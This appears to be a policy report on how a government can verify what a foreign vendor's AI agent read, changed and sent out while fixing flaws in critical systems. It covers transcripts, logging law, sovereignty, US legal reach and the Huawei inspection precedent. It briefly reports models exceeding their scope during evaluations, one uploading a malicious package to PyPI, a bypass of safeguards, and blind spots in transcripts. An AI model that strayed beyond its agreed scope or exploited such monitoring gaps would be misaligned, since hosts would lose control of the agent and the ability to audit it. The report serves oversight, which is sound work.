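# How a Government Can Verify What a Foreign AI Agent Did in Its Critical Systems

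## Foreign AI agents in national systems and what a host needs to know

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by issuing commands to other software and acting on the results. Since the spring of 2026, governments and infrastructure operators in Europe and elsewhere have used these agents to look for security flaws in the software they depend on and to write fixes. The best-known cases involve models from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, so for most countries the agent is foreign.

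Here, the *host* is the government or infrastructure operator whose systems the agent works in. The *vendor* is the foreign company that supplies the agent and usually runs its model. When the work is over, the host has to establish what the agent read, changed and sent out. Without preparation, the host will depend for much of this on what the vendor chooses to disclose.

### How an agent works and who holds the evidence

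The model at the centre of an agent only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. A separate piece of software, the *harness*, does so on its behalf. Suppose the task is to check a server for outdated encryption settings. The harness sends the model a description of the task and a list of available commands. The model produces a request to read a configuration file, and the harness reads the file and sends back the contents. The model then makes another request, such as to read a second file or run a test program, and the loop continues until the model writes a final report. Each of these requests is a *tool call*. The *transcript* is the record of the whole exchange: the instructions, the model's written reasoning, the tool calls and their results.

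An agent acts on the host's machines only through the harness, so the harness is an obvious place to watch it. But a single tool call can do anything from reading one line of a file to starting a program that opens ten thousand files and returns a count. In the latter case, the transcript contains the command and the count but does not list the files.

The vendor normally runs the model in its own data centres, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not hand out the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of their strongest systems. The harness, however, may run at the vendor, at the host, or at a security firm working for the host, and whoever runs it need not have written it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic offered trusted security teams the tools it had built to help its partners find flaws faster. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks,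 describes a system in which a security firm instead combines several companies' models with its own tools and automated harnesses. That system examined 3,915 open-source projects in two months and found 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities.

Wherever the harness runs, it has to send its text to the model on the vendor's servers. Those servers receive every instruction and result and generate every tool call and all the reasoning, so the vendor can assemble a full transcript. By default, the host has only what its servers and network equipment ordinarily log: logins, some file changes, and the volume of encrypted traffic to an address abroad. If the host runs the harness, it can also keep the tool calls and results, though vendors often share the reasoning only as a summary. The vendor, whose product the host wants to check, therefore starts with most of the evidence.

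A host can avoid this by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, on its own machines. The transcript then stays with the host, and nothing need go back to the model's maker. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre were testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones. The tests run on secure infrastructure, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026). A host still does not know in advance what the model will do, and Ofonagoro stresses that local deployment needs testing, access controls and oversight.

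### What the public cases confirm

In their announcements, companies often use "securing" or "defending" systems to describe three different activities. An agent that scans source code reads a copy of a program's text, which it can do on an isolated machine. An agent that tests a live system sends commands to equipment in use and may disturb it. An agent that installs a fix changes that equipment. Each activity carries more risk for the host than the one before, and the host needs more evidence afterwards.

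Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted organisations, began in early April 2026 with roughly 50 partners, who used Claude Mythos Preview to scan their own codebases. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Many partners also use the model to write patches (corrections to faulty code). Anthropic mentions penetration testing (simulated attacks that show how an intruder could exploit a weakness) only as a possible use, and it names no partner that lets the model install patches. Many of the new partners supply software that other organisations run, including governments, so a government may end up running code written by a foreign model without ever giving an AI agent access to its systems.

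On 10 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Here the model itself is being tested, and nobody has said that ENISA ran either model on EU systems as part of these tests.

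ENISA has used OpenAI's models for security work and found four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use. Fixes are available for all four. ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' emergency response team, also reviewed 27 software projects with models from several companies. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them, according to Zorz's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). That rate covers all the models together, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no separate figure for its own. The review covered source code, not running applications, according to a report by The Defiant cited in Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026).

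NATO's use is larger and less clearly described. OpenAI disclosed in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* (November 2026) that it works with NATO's Communications and Information Agency to give the alliance's core institutions access to its cybersecurity models, and that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word. The figure includes both input and output, and much of it may be repeated text, because the software running an agent commonly resends the earlier exchange with each new step. Even after allowing generously for repetition, there would be too much text for any staff of human reviewers to read in full.

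NATO gets access through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI lists the programme's uses as reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, validating vulnerabilities, and developing and testing fixes. Investigating suspicious activity presumably means reading data from live networks as well as scanning source code, but OpenAI has not described which NATO systems the models touch or whether any agent changes them. The clearest account of agents in action comes from an exercise, not a working military network. At Crossed Swords in Tallinn, from 2 to 6 November, participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI helped them.

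CERT Polska, Poland's response team, has the best-documented case among the national agencies with access. It found six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment with the help of OpenAI's models. Zorz adds that the team's researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stop the attacks it had seen. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to help defend civilian infrastructure, where far more is at stake, but the published description covers only finding weaknesses and developing and testing fixes.

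The programmes of autumn 2026 come closer to installation. On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for operators such as water utilities and electricity grids (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). The programme would start in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend the model to partner countries within weeks. OpenAI had already helped American states and utilities after attacks on water systems. Their teams reviewed code and system configurations, developed patches and confirmed fixes while the water kept running. This is evidence of repairs to infrastructure in service, but OpenAI does not specify whether an agent or an engineer installed the patches, and it was a domestic vendor for these utilities.

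Anthropic followed on 8 October with its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which supplies models, onsite engineers and threat research to security and industrial firms including Accenture, Dragos, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. The firms are meant to find and fix vulnerabilities in their customers' systems, and Anthropic said that several were already using its model Claude to do so. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure*, pointed out that it was unclear how the firms would test and deploy fixes without disrupting a utility's operations. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, reported that the company has also offered models and support to more than half of the US states and to large operators, for scanning and patching code, incident response and red teaming (simulated attacks).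 The red teaming offer involves testing live systems, and the number of states and operators that accepted it is not public. For a host abroad, the programme would also add a third party, since a security firm would work between the grid operator and the vendor and might well run the harness.

The public evidence is strong for scanning, good for writing patches and thin for live testing. No one has confirmed in any of these cases that a foreign vendor's agent installed a fix on a live national system by itself, though it may already have happened under an unpublished contract. The companies are heading that way. Anthropic's long-term goal, as Johnson reports it, is to automate most triage and patching. Anthropic now regards verifying and patching flaws, rather than finding them, as the bottleneck.

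### What is public about the access terms

Most of what the two companies have published about their terms concerns how far the vendor can trust the host. Glasswing partners must meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get the model. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". These conditions are reasonable because attackers could use the same model to find flaws, but they do little to help a host check on the vendor. An OpenAI cybersecurity action plan lists "Preserving visibility and control in deployment" as one of its five pillars, but a vendor's policy aim does not give a foreign government the right to see anything.

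The talks between the EU and Anthropic are the only known case of a host raising the issue itself. An ENISA spokesperson told the Financial Times that the parties were still negotiating the conditions. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* relays the newspaper's report, citing people familiar with the talks, that these conditions included how much access the American company itself would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, by Pisonero Hernández, cites a source close to the matter who described the European priority in similar terms, as a framework for "secure access" to the model. The issue is probably hard to settle because a vendor that fears misuse of its model will want to monitor what users do with it, and the more closely it monitors a European agency's work, the more it learns about European systems.

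ENISA got Anthropic's most powerful model in September, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Neither side has published how the question of access to EU systems was resolved. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* adds that it remains unclear what "access" means, and that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration of the model ENISA has. NATO's early talks with OpenAI concerned the alliance's unclassified networks, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal, OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*, and the November announcement left it unclear whether that limit still holds.

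Neither company appears to have published, for any of these arrangements, who keeps the transcripts and for how long, whether the host may have a copy, which of the vendor's staff can read them, or in which country the model runs. The contracts may well cover all of this. Access can also be withdrawn. In June the US government made Anthropic temporarily suspend foreign users' access to Mythos 5, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

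### Five questions, and a grid operator

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a national grid operator lets a foreign vendor's agent work for three days on 400 of the operator's servers. The agent's job is to look for flaws, write fixes and install those that the operator's staff approve. The harness runs on a machine inside the operator's network, and the model runs in the vendor's country. Over the three days, the agent makes 20,000 tool calls, or about one every 13 seconds. An engineer who spent one minute on each call would need more than eight working weeks to review them all.

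Afterwards the operator has five things to find out:

- Did the agent stay in scope?
- What did it read?
- What did it change?
- What left the country?
- Was it the agreed software and model?

An agent's scope is the machines, kinds of action and hours that the operator agreed to. An agent can exceed it without anyone intending harm. In September Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations. The Next Web reports that one of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository; BDM describes only an attempt. On the grid, a tool call addressed to a 401st server would be easy to spot in a complete list of tool calls. But if the agent started a program on a permitted server and that program contacted the 401st on its own, the list might not show the contact.

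Reading is the hardest of the five to establish afterwards, because it alters nothing. A password file or a map of the control network looks the same after an agent has opened it. Only a record made at the time will show that the agent read it, so the operator has to arrange for one before the agent starts.

Changes are easier to investigate. The operator can compare a server's state before and after the work to see the patches and any other differences, such as a leftover temporary file, a new user account, or a setting that somebody loosened for a test and forgot to restore. The comparison will not show who made each change, because in three days on 400 servers the operator's own staff and automatic updates will also have changed a good deal.

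What the agent read can differ from what left the country. The model is abroad, so whatever the harness returns to it crosses the border, but the agent's tools may read far more than that. A search through a thousand files, for example, may send back only ten lines. Data can also leave without going to the model, if a command run on a server opens its own connection to somewhere else. The operator needs to know about both routes, but the vendor's transcript directly records only the traffic to the model.

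The operator sees text arriving over a network connection and cannot tell from it with certainty which model produced it. Vendors often release new versions, sometimes with different safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, for example, came out on 1 September, nine days before the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Suppose the grid operator spent a month in the spring testing one version on a copy of its network. Those tests are good evidence about the three days in autumn only if the same version did the work then, with the same harness and settings.

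## Agreeing the legal terms before the agent is let in

The grid operator needs evidence to answer its five questions, and a company subject to another country's courts and ministries will hold much of it. The contract the operator signs before letting the agent in mostly determines what it can demand later. International law protects the operator less than one might expect, and EU law has a gap in the area where these agents work.

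### What a state's permission covers

When one state does something on another's territory that would normally be unlawful, such as stationing troops there, the other state's consent makes it lawful. Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, this holds only "to the extent that the act remains within the limits of that consent". The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, adopted the Articles in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments often treat them as a statement of existing law.

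According to the Commission's commentary, a state that lets foreign airliners cross its airspace has not agreed to flights carrying troops, and permission to station troops until a certain date does not cover the day after. But a visiting force that only breaks a side condition, such as paying rent for its barracks, has done wrong without becoming an army of occupation.

A host that invites an AI agent should make the same distinction in writing. A list of 400 servers and three dates limits the permission itself, so work on any other server is unauthorised. A promise to deliver the logs within a week may be only a side condition. In that case, a vendor that broke the promise would be in breach of contract, but its agent's access would still have been authorised.

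The consent also has to be valid. The state must actually express it, and it isn't enough that the state would have agreed if asked. Error, fraud or coercion can invalidate it, and whoever gives it must have the authority to do so. An operator's head of IT can presumably buy software, but it's much less clear whether they could admit a foreign government to the national grid. Approval after the event counts as a waiver, so a host that discovers an intrusion and does not object may lose its right to complain.

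### When a vendor's act is also its government's

Article 20 governs dealings between states, but Anthropic and OpenAI are companies. A state is not normally responsible for what private firms do. The Articles make exceptions when the law empowers a firm to exercise governmental authority (Article 5), when a firm acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), and when the state later adopts the firm's conduct as its own (Article 11).

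In 1986 the International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in Nicaragua's case against the United States over its support for the contra rebels. The court held the United States responsible for that support but did not attribute the rebels' abuses to it, because that would have required proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, "overall control", but its case concerned organised armed forces and the guilt of an individual. State ownership of a company does not by itself make the company's acts those of the state, so a subsidy or government contract for an AI vendor would be far from enough.

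If an American agency specifically instructed the vendor to have its agent copy a map of the control network while it patched the servers, the copying would be an act of the United States, and the operator's consent to patching would not cover it. But a state that makes such a claim generally has to prove it, and the instruction would almost certainly be secret. The operator's logs might show that the agent copied the map, but not that a government had asked for it.

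### Whether copying data violates sovereignty

Even with proof of an instruction, the host would have to show that the act broke a rule. The usual starting point is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by a group of international lawyers. Its Rule 4 forbids states to conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Schmitt and Vihul, 2017), written by two members of the group, explains how its 19 experts understood the rule. An operation can violate sovereignty by infringing the target state's territorial integrity, or by interfering with inherently governmental functions such as elections, tax collection or national defence. The experts agreed that an operation infringes territorial integrity if it causes physical damage or a loss of function that requires physical repair, such as replacing hard drives, but they disagreed about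 milder effects.

Schmitt and Vihul hold that remote spying does not by itself violate sovereignty, though the method or its effects may. The operator may well worry most about an agent that quietly copies its network plans and leaves everything working. On Schmitt and Vihul's view, that copying might break no rule of international law, even if a foreign government had ordered it.

Governments disagree about when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. CCDCOE's *Sovereignty*, an entry in a legal database that NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn helps to run, sets out their positions. France counts any unauthorised penetration of its systems by another state as a breach. Canada wrote in 2022 that forcing someone to reinstall an operating system probably isn't a breach, and that spying isn't either. *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace* defends a view closer to France's.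 It argues that if sovereignty is the exclusive right to decide who enters, unauthorised presence is a violation whatever its effects.

There is also a more basic dispute about whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break. Chatham House describes the view that it is only a background principle, and that an intrusion too mild to count as prohibited intervention may be unfriendly but is not unlawful. Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, two lawyers who had worked for the US Department of Defense, took this view and feared that a strict rule would prevent operations against terrorists' servers abroad. Schmitt and Vihul reply with the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice found that British minesweeping in Albanian waters had violated Albania's sovereignty, without finding an unlawful intervention or use of force. That finding is hard to explain if sovereignty is only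 a background principle.

Most NATO members now agree with them, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarises a 2026 paper from the same Tallinn centre. Of the 32 allies, 27 have a position on record, ten of them only through a joint EU declaration. The United Kingdom treats sovereignty as a principle, and the United States has given that view some support. This is awkward for a host with an American vendor, because the US government is the one most able to instruct the vendor, and it leans towards the reading that restrains it least.

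The French test would suit the operator best, but it depends on what "unauthorised" means, and the agent was given access by agreement. If the contract allows "access to the operator's systems as needed", almost nothing the agent does is unauthorised. Criminal law has a similar weakness. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems covers intentional access without right, and it may be impossible to show that any person intended what an agent did on its own. The host would therefore have to rely on the contract for a remedy in most of the cases that could plausibly arise.

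### Whose courts can reach the logs

The transcript of the three days may contain passwords, network maps and a list of unfixed flaws. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or other legal process can require communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if it is stored abroad. An AI vendor that hosts its model probably counts as such a provider. If it does, moving the transcript from Virginia to Frankfurt would not protect it from such a demand.

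Officials need legal process to obtain data under the Act, and the provider can contest it. But the special procedure for objecting that disclosure would break another country's law is available only if that country has an agreement with the United States under the Act, as the United Kingdom and Australia do. Otherwise, the provider has to rely on the general willingness of American courts to weigh foreign interests.

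By contrast, Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, obliges cloud and similar providers to take all adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with EU or national law. A foreign order has legal force by itself only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Without one, and where obeying would risk breaking EU or national law, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and give reasons, and allows a court there to review the provider's objection and take European interests into account. Even then, the provider must hand over as little as it can. It must also tell the customer beforehand, unless the request serves law enforcement and must be kept secret to be effective.

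So a vendor could face an American order to disclose data and a European duty to resist. But Article 32 covers only data held in the EU, and that limit matters more to the grid operator. In the example, the model runs in the vendor's country, so the vendor's copy of the transcript is probably there too, outside the article's protection. The article would cover a copy that a European cloud provider kept for the operator. Personal data in the logs, such as the names of the operator's staff, comes under the EU's general data protection rules instead.

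On 10 June 2025, a French Senate committee of inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without French consent. Carniaux, under oath, said he could not. He added that this had never happened, and that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded. He was speaking about ordinary cloud data, not AI agents, but an American AI vendor would be in much the same position. It could promise to resist an order, but would have to obey if it lost in court.

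Findings might also reach a government outside the courts. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic undertook to notify US officials of significant misuse patterns, give them its threat intelligence before publication, and take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. These are sensible commitments for an American company, but Anthropic does not say whether flaws found in a foreign customer's network would go into the clearinghouse. A government that learns of an unpatched flaw in another country's grid could use it for defence or attack, so the host should settle in writing whether such flaws may be shared.

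### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected defenders. Three days later, the company received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security without giving details. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

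The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence, and Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said those weeks were meant to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

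The sequence in which access returned matters to a foreign host. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. But on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to expand Mythos 5 access to its other partners, domestic and foreign. According to an update on 1 July, access to both models had been restored, but the update didn't specify when each foreign partner got Mythos 5 back. Foreign defenders had neither caused the controls nor had a part in deciding when they ended.

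Suppose this had happened on the second evening of the grid operator's three days. The agent would have stopped with some servers patched, others not, and perhaps a few changed but not tested. The operator's engineers would have had to work out what it had done, using their own logs if they had any. Without logs, they would have needed the transcript and someone at the vendor to explain it.

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that customers lost their stored data or that its staff stopped answering them. The order applied to the models, but a wider one could affect data and support too. Even this order barred the company's foreign employees from using the models, which they might have needed to reconstruct a customer's session. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", which Hengesbaugh's *Thought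 for the week* suggests helps to explain the ban. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, had not seen the order but expected it to rest partly on these rules.

The host would have little legal recourse. Unless a treaty or trade agreement forbids it, a state is generally free to stop its companies from supplying a service abroad, and vendors' contracts commonly excuse them when they obey a government order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws the broader lesson that allies can lose access to a leading model overnight if the US government decides to cut them off. The June case was short and ended well, but the next dispute may not be about a flaw that the vendor can fix in two weeks.

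### What the law already requires someone to record

The EU's AI Act contains some logging duties. Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts a matching duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In the example, the operator is the deployer and the vendor is probably the provider. If the operator had built its own harness and put the whole system into service under its own name, it could be the provider itself.

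All of this applies only if the agent counts as "high-risk". For electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, the Act's list covers AI systems used as safety components. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. An agent that only finds and fixes security flaws therefore probably falls outside the category, and Articles 12, 19 and 26 would not apply to it. Recitals guide interpretation but are not themselves binding, so there is some room for argument. The classification could also change if the same agent took on another job, such as monitoring pressure in a gas pipeline. Even so, a grid operator would be unwise to rely on the Act to require logs.

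The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. An agent that scans an intelligence service's network is therefore outside the Act, but one that scans a tax office's network is not excluded just because the work concerns security.

The start date of the Act's high-risk duties is another obstacle. The Act as adopted in 2024 set it at 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, for the uses on the Act's list, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Whatever date finally applies to a particular system, a host that needs logs for a job this winter should get them by contract.

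RUSI notes that the Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, carry out evaluations and appoint independent experts to help. The Office could use these powers to learn how a model behaves in general, but they would not show the operator what the model did on its servers on a particular day.

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, applies more directly, although it does not mention agents. It requires operators of essential services to manage the security risks from their suppliers and report significant incidents on a fixed schedule. Operators must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Member states implement the directive through their own laws, so details differ between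 countries, and it exempts public bodies that work in national security, defence or law enforcement.

Suppose one of the agent's patches fails at two o'clock on Tuesday morning and the control room can no longer monitor several substations. If this is a significant incident and the staff notice at once, the early warning is due by two on Wednesday morning and must indicate whether they suspect a malicious act. To answer that, they have to know whether the agent made a mistake, followed somebody's instruction or had nothing to do with the failure. The final report, which may be due some 33 days after the failure, must give the likely root cause. Anthropic introduced a requirement to keep customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. A vendor that deleted its transcripts on day 30 could destroy the best evidence of the cause just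 before the report was due.

Several of these laws are changing. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that EU governments were negotiating amendments to both NIS2 and the Data Act in April 2026. One aim is to remove overlaps between duties to report incidents. In January, the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict high-risk foreign suppliers in critical sectors. Around the start of June, it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to expand Europe's own computing capacity. The Parliament and the Council usually take more than a year to agree on laws of this size. The proposals suggest where policy is going, but they give no rights to a host signing a contract in 2026.

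India shows that a country can demand evidence without first deciding what kind of AI system it is dealing with. In April 2022 its national response team, CERT-In, directed companies, data centres and government bodies to keep the logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days, synchronise their clocks to official time sources and report listed incidents within six hours. The directions originally called for the logs to stay within Indian jurisdiction, but CERT-In later explained that organisations may also store them abroad if they can produce them on request.

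For a grid operator, the Indian rule is better than the AI Act's in one respect, because it applies to the servers whether or not an agent is working on them. But it is blunt, since six hours is very little time to understand an incident, and a duty to keep logs does not ensure that they contain the right things. An ordinary server log may record that the agent's account logged in but not the thousand files it read.

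### What to put in the contract

Most official texts on supplier contracts predate AI agents, but they cover the right subjects. The most specific list of contract terms is in a 2024 EU regulation that implements NIS2 for cloud companies, managed security firms and other digital providers. The regulation does not bind grid operators, but they can still borrow from it. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, goes further on audits and on leaving a supplier. The European Commission has also published voluntary model clauses for public bodies that buy AI.

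| Term | What the official texts provide | What the grid operator still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of logs | The model clauses call for automatic logging. The 2024 regulation requires firms to back up their logs and protect them from unauthorised changes. | Who holds the transcript, and whether the operator gets a copy every day or only on request |
| Retention | A 2021 White House memorandum told US federal agencies to keep important logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 more in an archive. | How long each side keeps its copy, and whether deletion stops once anyone suspects an incident |
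| Audit | The 2024 regulation lists a right to audit the supplier or to receive audit reports. DORA gives banks full rights of access and inspection for critical services. | Whether an audit reaches the transcript itself or only the vendor's security certificates |
| Incident notice | The 2024 regulation expects suppliers to report incidents that endanger the customer "without undue delay". | A fixed number of hours, short enough to leave time for the operator's own 24-hour warning |
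| Exit | The 2024 regulation covers the return and disposal of information when the contract ends. DORA adds a transition period. | What the vendor owes if its government stops the work halfway through |

Two of these terms conflict, because keeping the transcript longer makes it more useful to an investigator but also gives an American court more time to order the vendor to produce it. The operator could reduce the conflict by keeping the long-term copy itself and having the vendor delete its copy early. But a vendor that watches for misuse has its own reasons to retain data, as Anthropic's 30-day rule shows, and a smaller customer may not be able to negotiate an exception.

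Exit clauses are the weakest part of the legal terms. The Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to switch to another provider, with at most two months' notice and normally a 30-day transition. That helps a host that is leaving a vendor over price, but it would have done little on the evening of 12 June. A contract cannot override a government order, though a vendor can promise to fight one. According to RUSI, Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European services. But a lawsuit may take months, and a right to request evidence at the end may be worthless by then, so the host needs its evidence delivered as the work proceeds.

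### The dispute over sovereignty rules

If foreign governments can override vendors' contracts, a host might refuse foreign vendors altogether, or accept them only on conditions that put them beyond their governments' reach. France already sets such conditions for cloud services seeking its SecNumCloud label. A provider must be protected from non-European law, and non-European shareholders may hold no more than 24% each or 39% together. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could run its own service under those terms.

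The argument for such rules is about control and continuity, and Tanner, Kerry and colleagues accept much of it in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026). Governments have good reason to fear leaks of intelligence from military data on a foreign company's cloud, and few would want an adversary's technology to help manage their power grid. They have also learned from export controls that a supplier can cut them off. The paper was written in February. Four months later allies were cut off as well, and RUSI expected the episode to strengthen the push for home-grown models in Europe and to make open-weight models more attractive elsewhere.

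Tanner and colleagues counter that almost no country can be independent at every level, from minerals and chips to models and skilled people. A domestic system may cost more and still be slower, less reliable or less secure than a foreign one, and governments may pay for data centres that nobody uses. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country maps what it depends on, spreads the risk over several suppliers and insists on technical standards that let it switch between them. The work comes from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies. Both receive donations from large American technology companies, which would lose business under strict sovereignty rules. Both say that donations do not influence their findings, and the point about chips and minerals is hard to dispute regardless.

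If the permitted model misses a flaw in the grid that the best model would have found, the flaw stays there, and an attacker with the better model may find it. The size of this risk depends on the gap between the models. When Anthropic examined the report that had led to the June order, it found that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. But those flaws were simple, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model had revealed nothing special. RUSI judged that open models were catching up on some cybersecurity tests but that closed models still led in the hardest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw.

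The June order seems to me to strengthen the case for a fallback more than the case for a ban. A host with a second model ready would have lost some quality for 19 days, while a host that had banned foreign models would have accepted that loss all year. A fallback does not keep a transcript from a foreign court, so if disclosure is the main fear, running the model on the host's own hardware would help. But a domestic vendor's agent can also stray onto the 401st server, and a rule about who owns the vendor does not create a record of what the agent read.

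Hengesbaugh recommends that companies consider building in redundancy across several models, but concedes that such a fallback may be costly and inefficient. The grid operator would have to test two agents on the copy of its network instead of one, negotiate two sets of terms and keep staff who know both systems. It would also have to decide in advance whether the second agent may take over a half-finished job, and how much of the first agent's transcript it should see.

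## What earlier checks on foreign suppliers and operators achieved

The value of a right to inspect depends on what an inspection can reveal, and governments had learned something about this before AI agents arrived. Britain spent a decade examining the source code of Huawei's telecoms equipment. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened its code to outside reviewers. More than two dozen countries have let American military teams search their networks for intruders, and ten countries took part in a campaign in which a French security firm's server deleted malware from infected computers. In each case, the host had to decide how far to trust foreign code or staff inside its systems, and it relied partly on the foreigners' cooperation to check them.

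### Matching Huawei's source code to its equipment

In November 2010 Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The laboratory examined Huawei products used in British phone and broadband networks. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, approved HCSEC's programme of work.

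From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre and reported each year to the national security adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. That audit did not cover the quality of the technical work or who could get into the centre's computers.

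The inspectors had unusually deep access. They could read source code, take hardware apart and run tests on replicas of the operators' networks. In 2019 they completed 42 product evaluations and met the NCSC's target of examining every relevant product at least every two years.

But a compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a binary, the program that runs on the equipment. An inspector can learn about the equipment from source code only if the binary came from that source. In 2011 HCSEC first tried to show that it did, and failed. Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only a subset of the code, for the features that British operators had bought. The HCSEC Oversight Board noted in its 2018 report that every new package contained more code than before. Huawei did not finish sending the full code until 2017, so the centre inspected an incomplete copy for most of its first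 seven years.

Even with the full code, the inspectors could not compile it and compare the results, because Huawei's own engineers could not reliably build the same binary twice. With a great deal of work, the two sides got one product, used in broadband networks, to build repeatably. The HCSEC Oversight Board expected British operators to install that version soon and the rest of the range to follow by mid-2020. A year later, the board reported that no operator had been able to install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

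By then HCSEC had also found out why the builds differed. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its outdated tools could produce different output from the same input. The board concluded that nobody could be confident that the code HCSEC had read was the code running in British networks.

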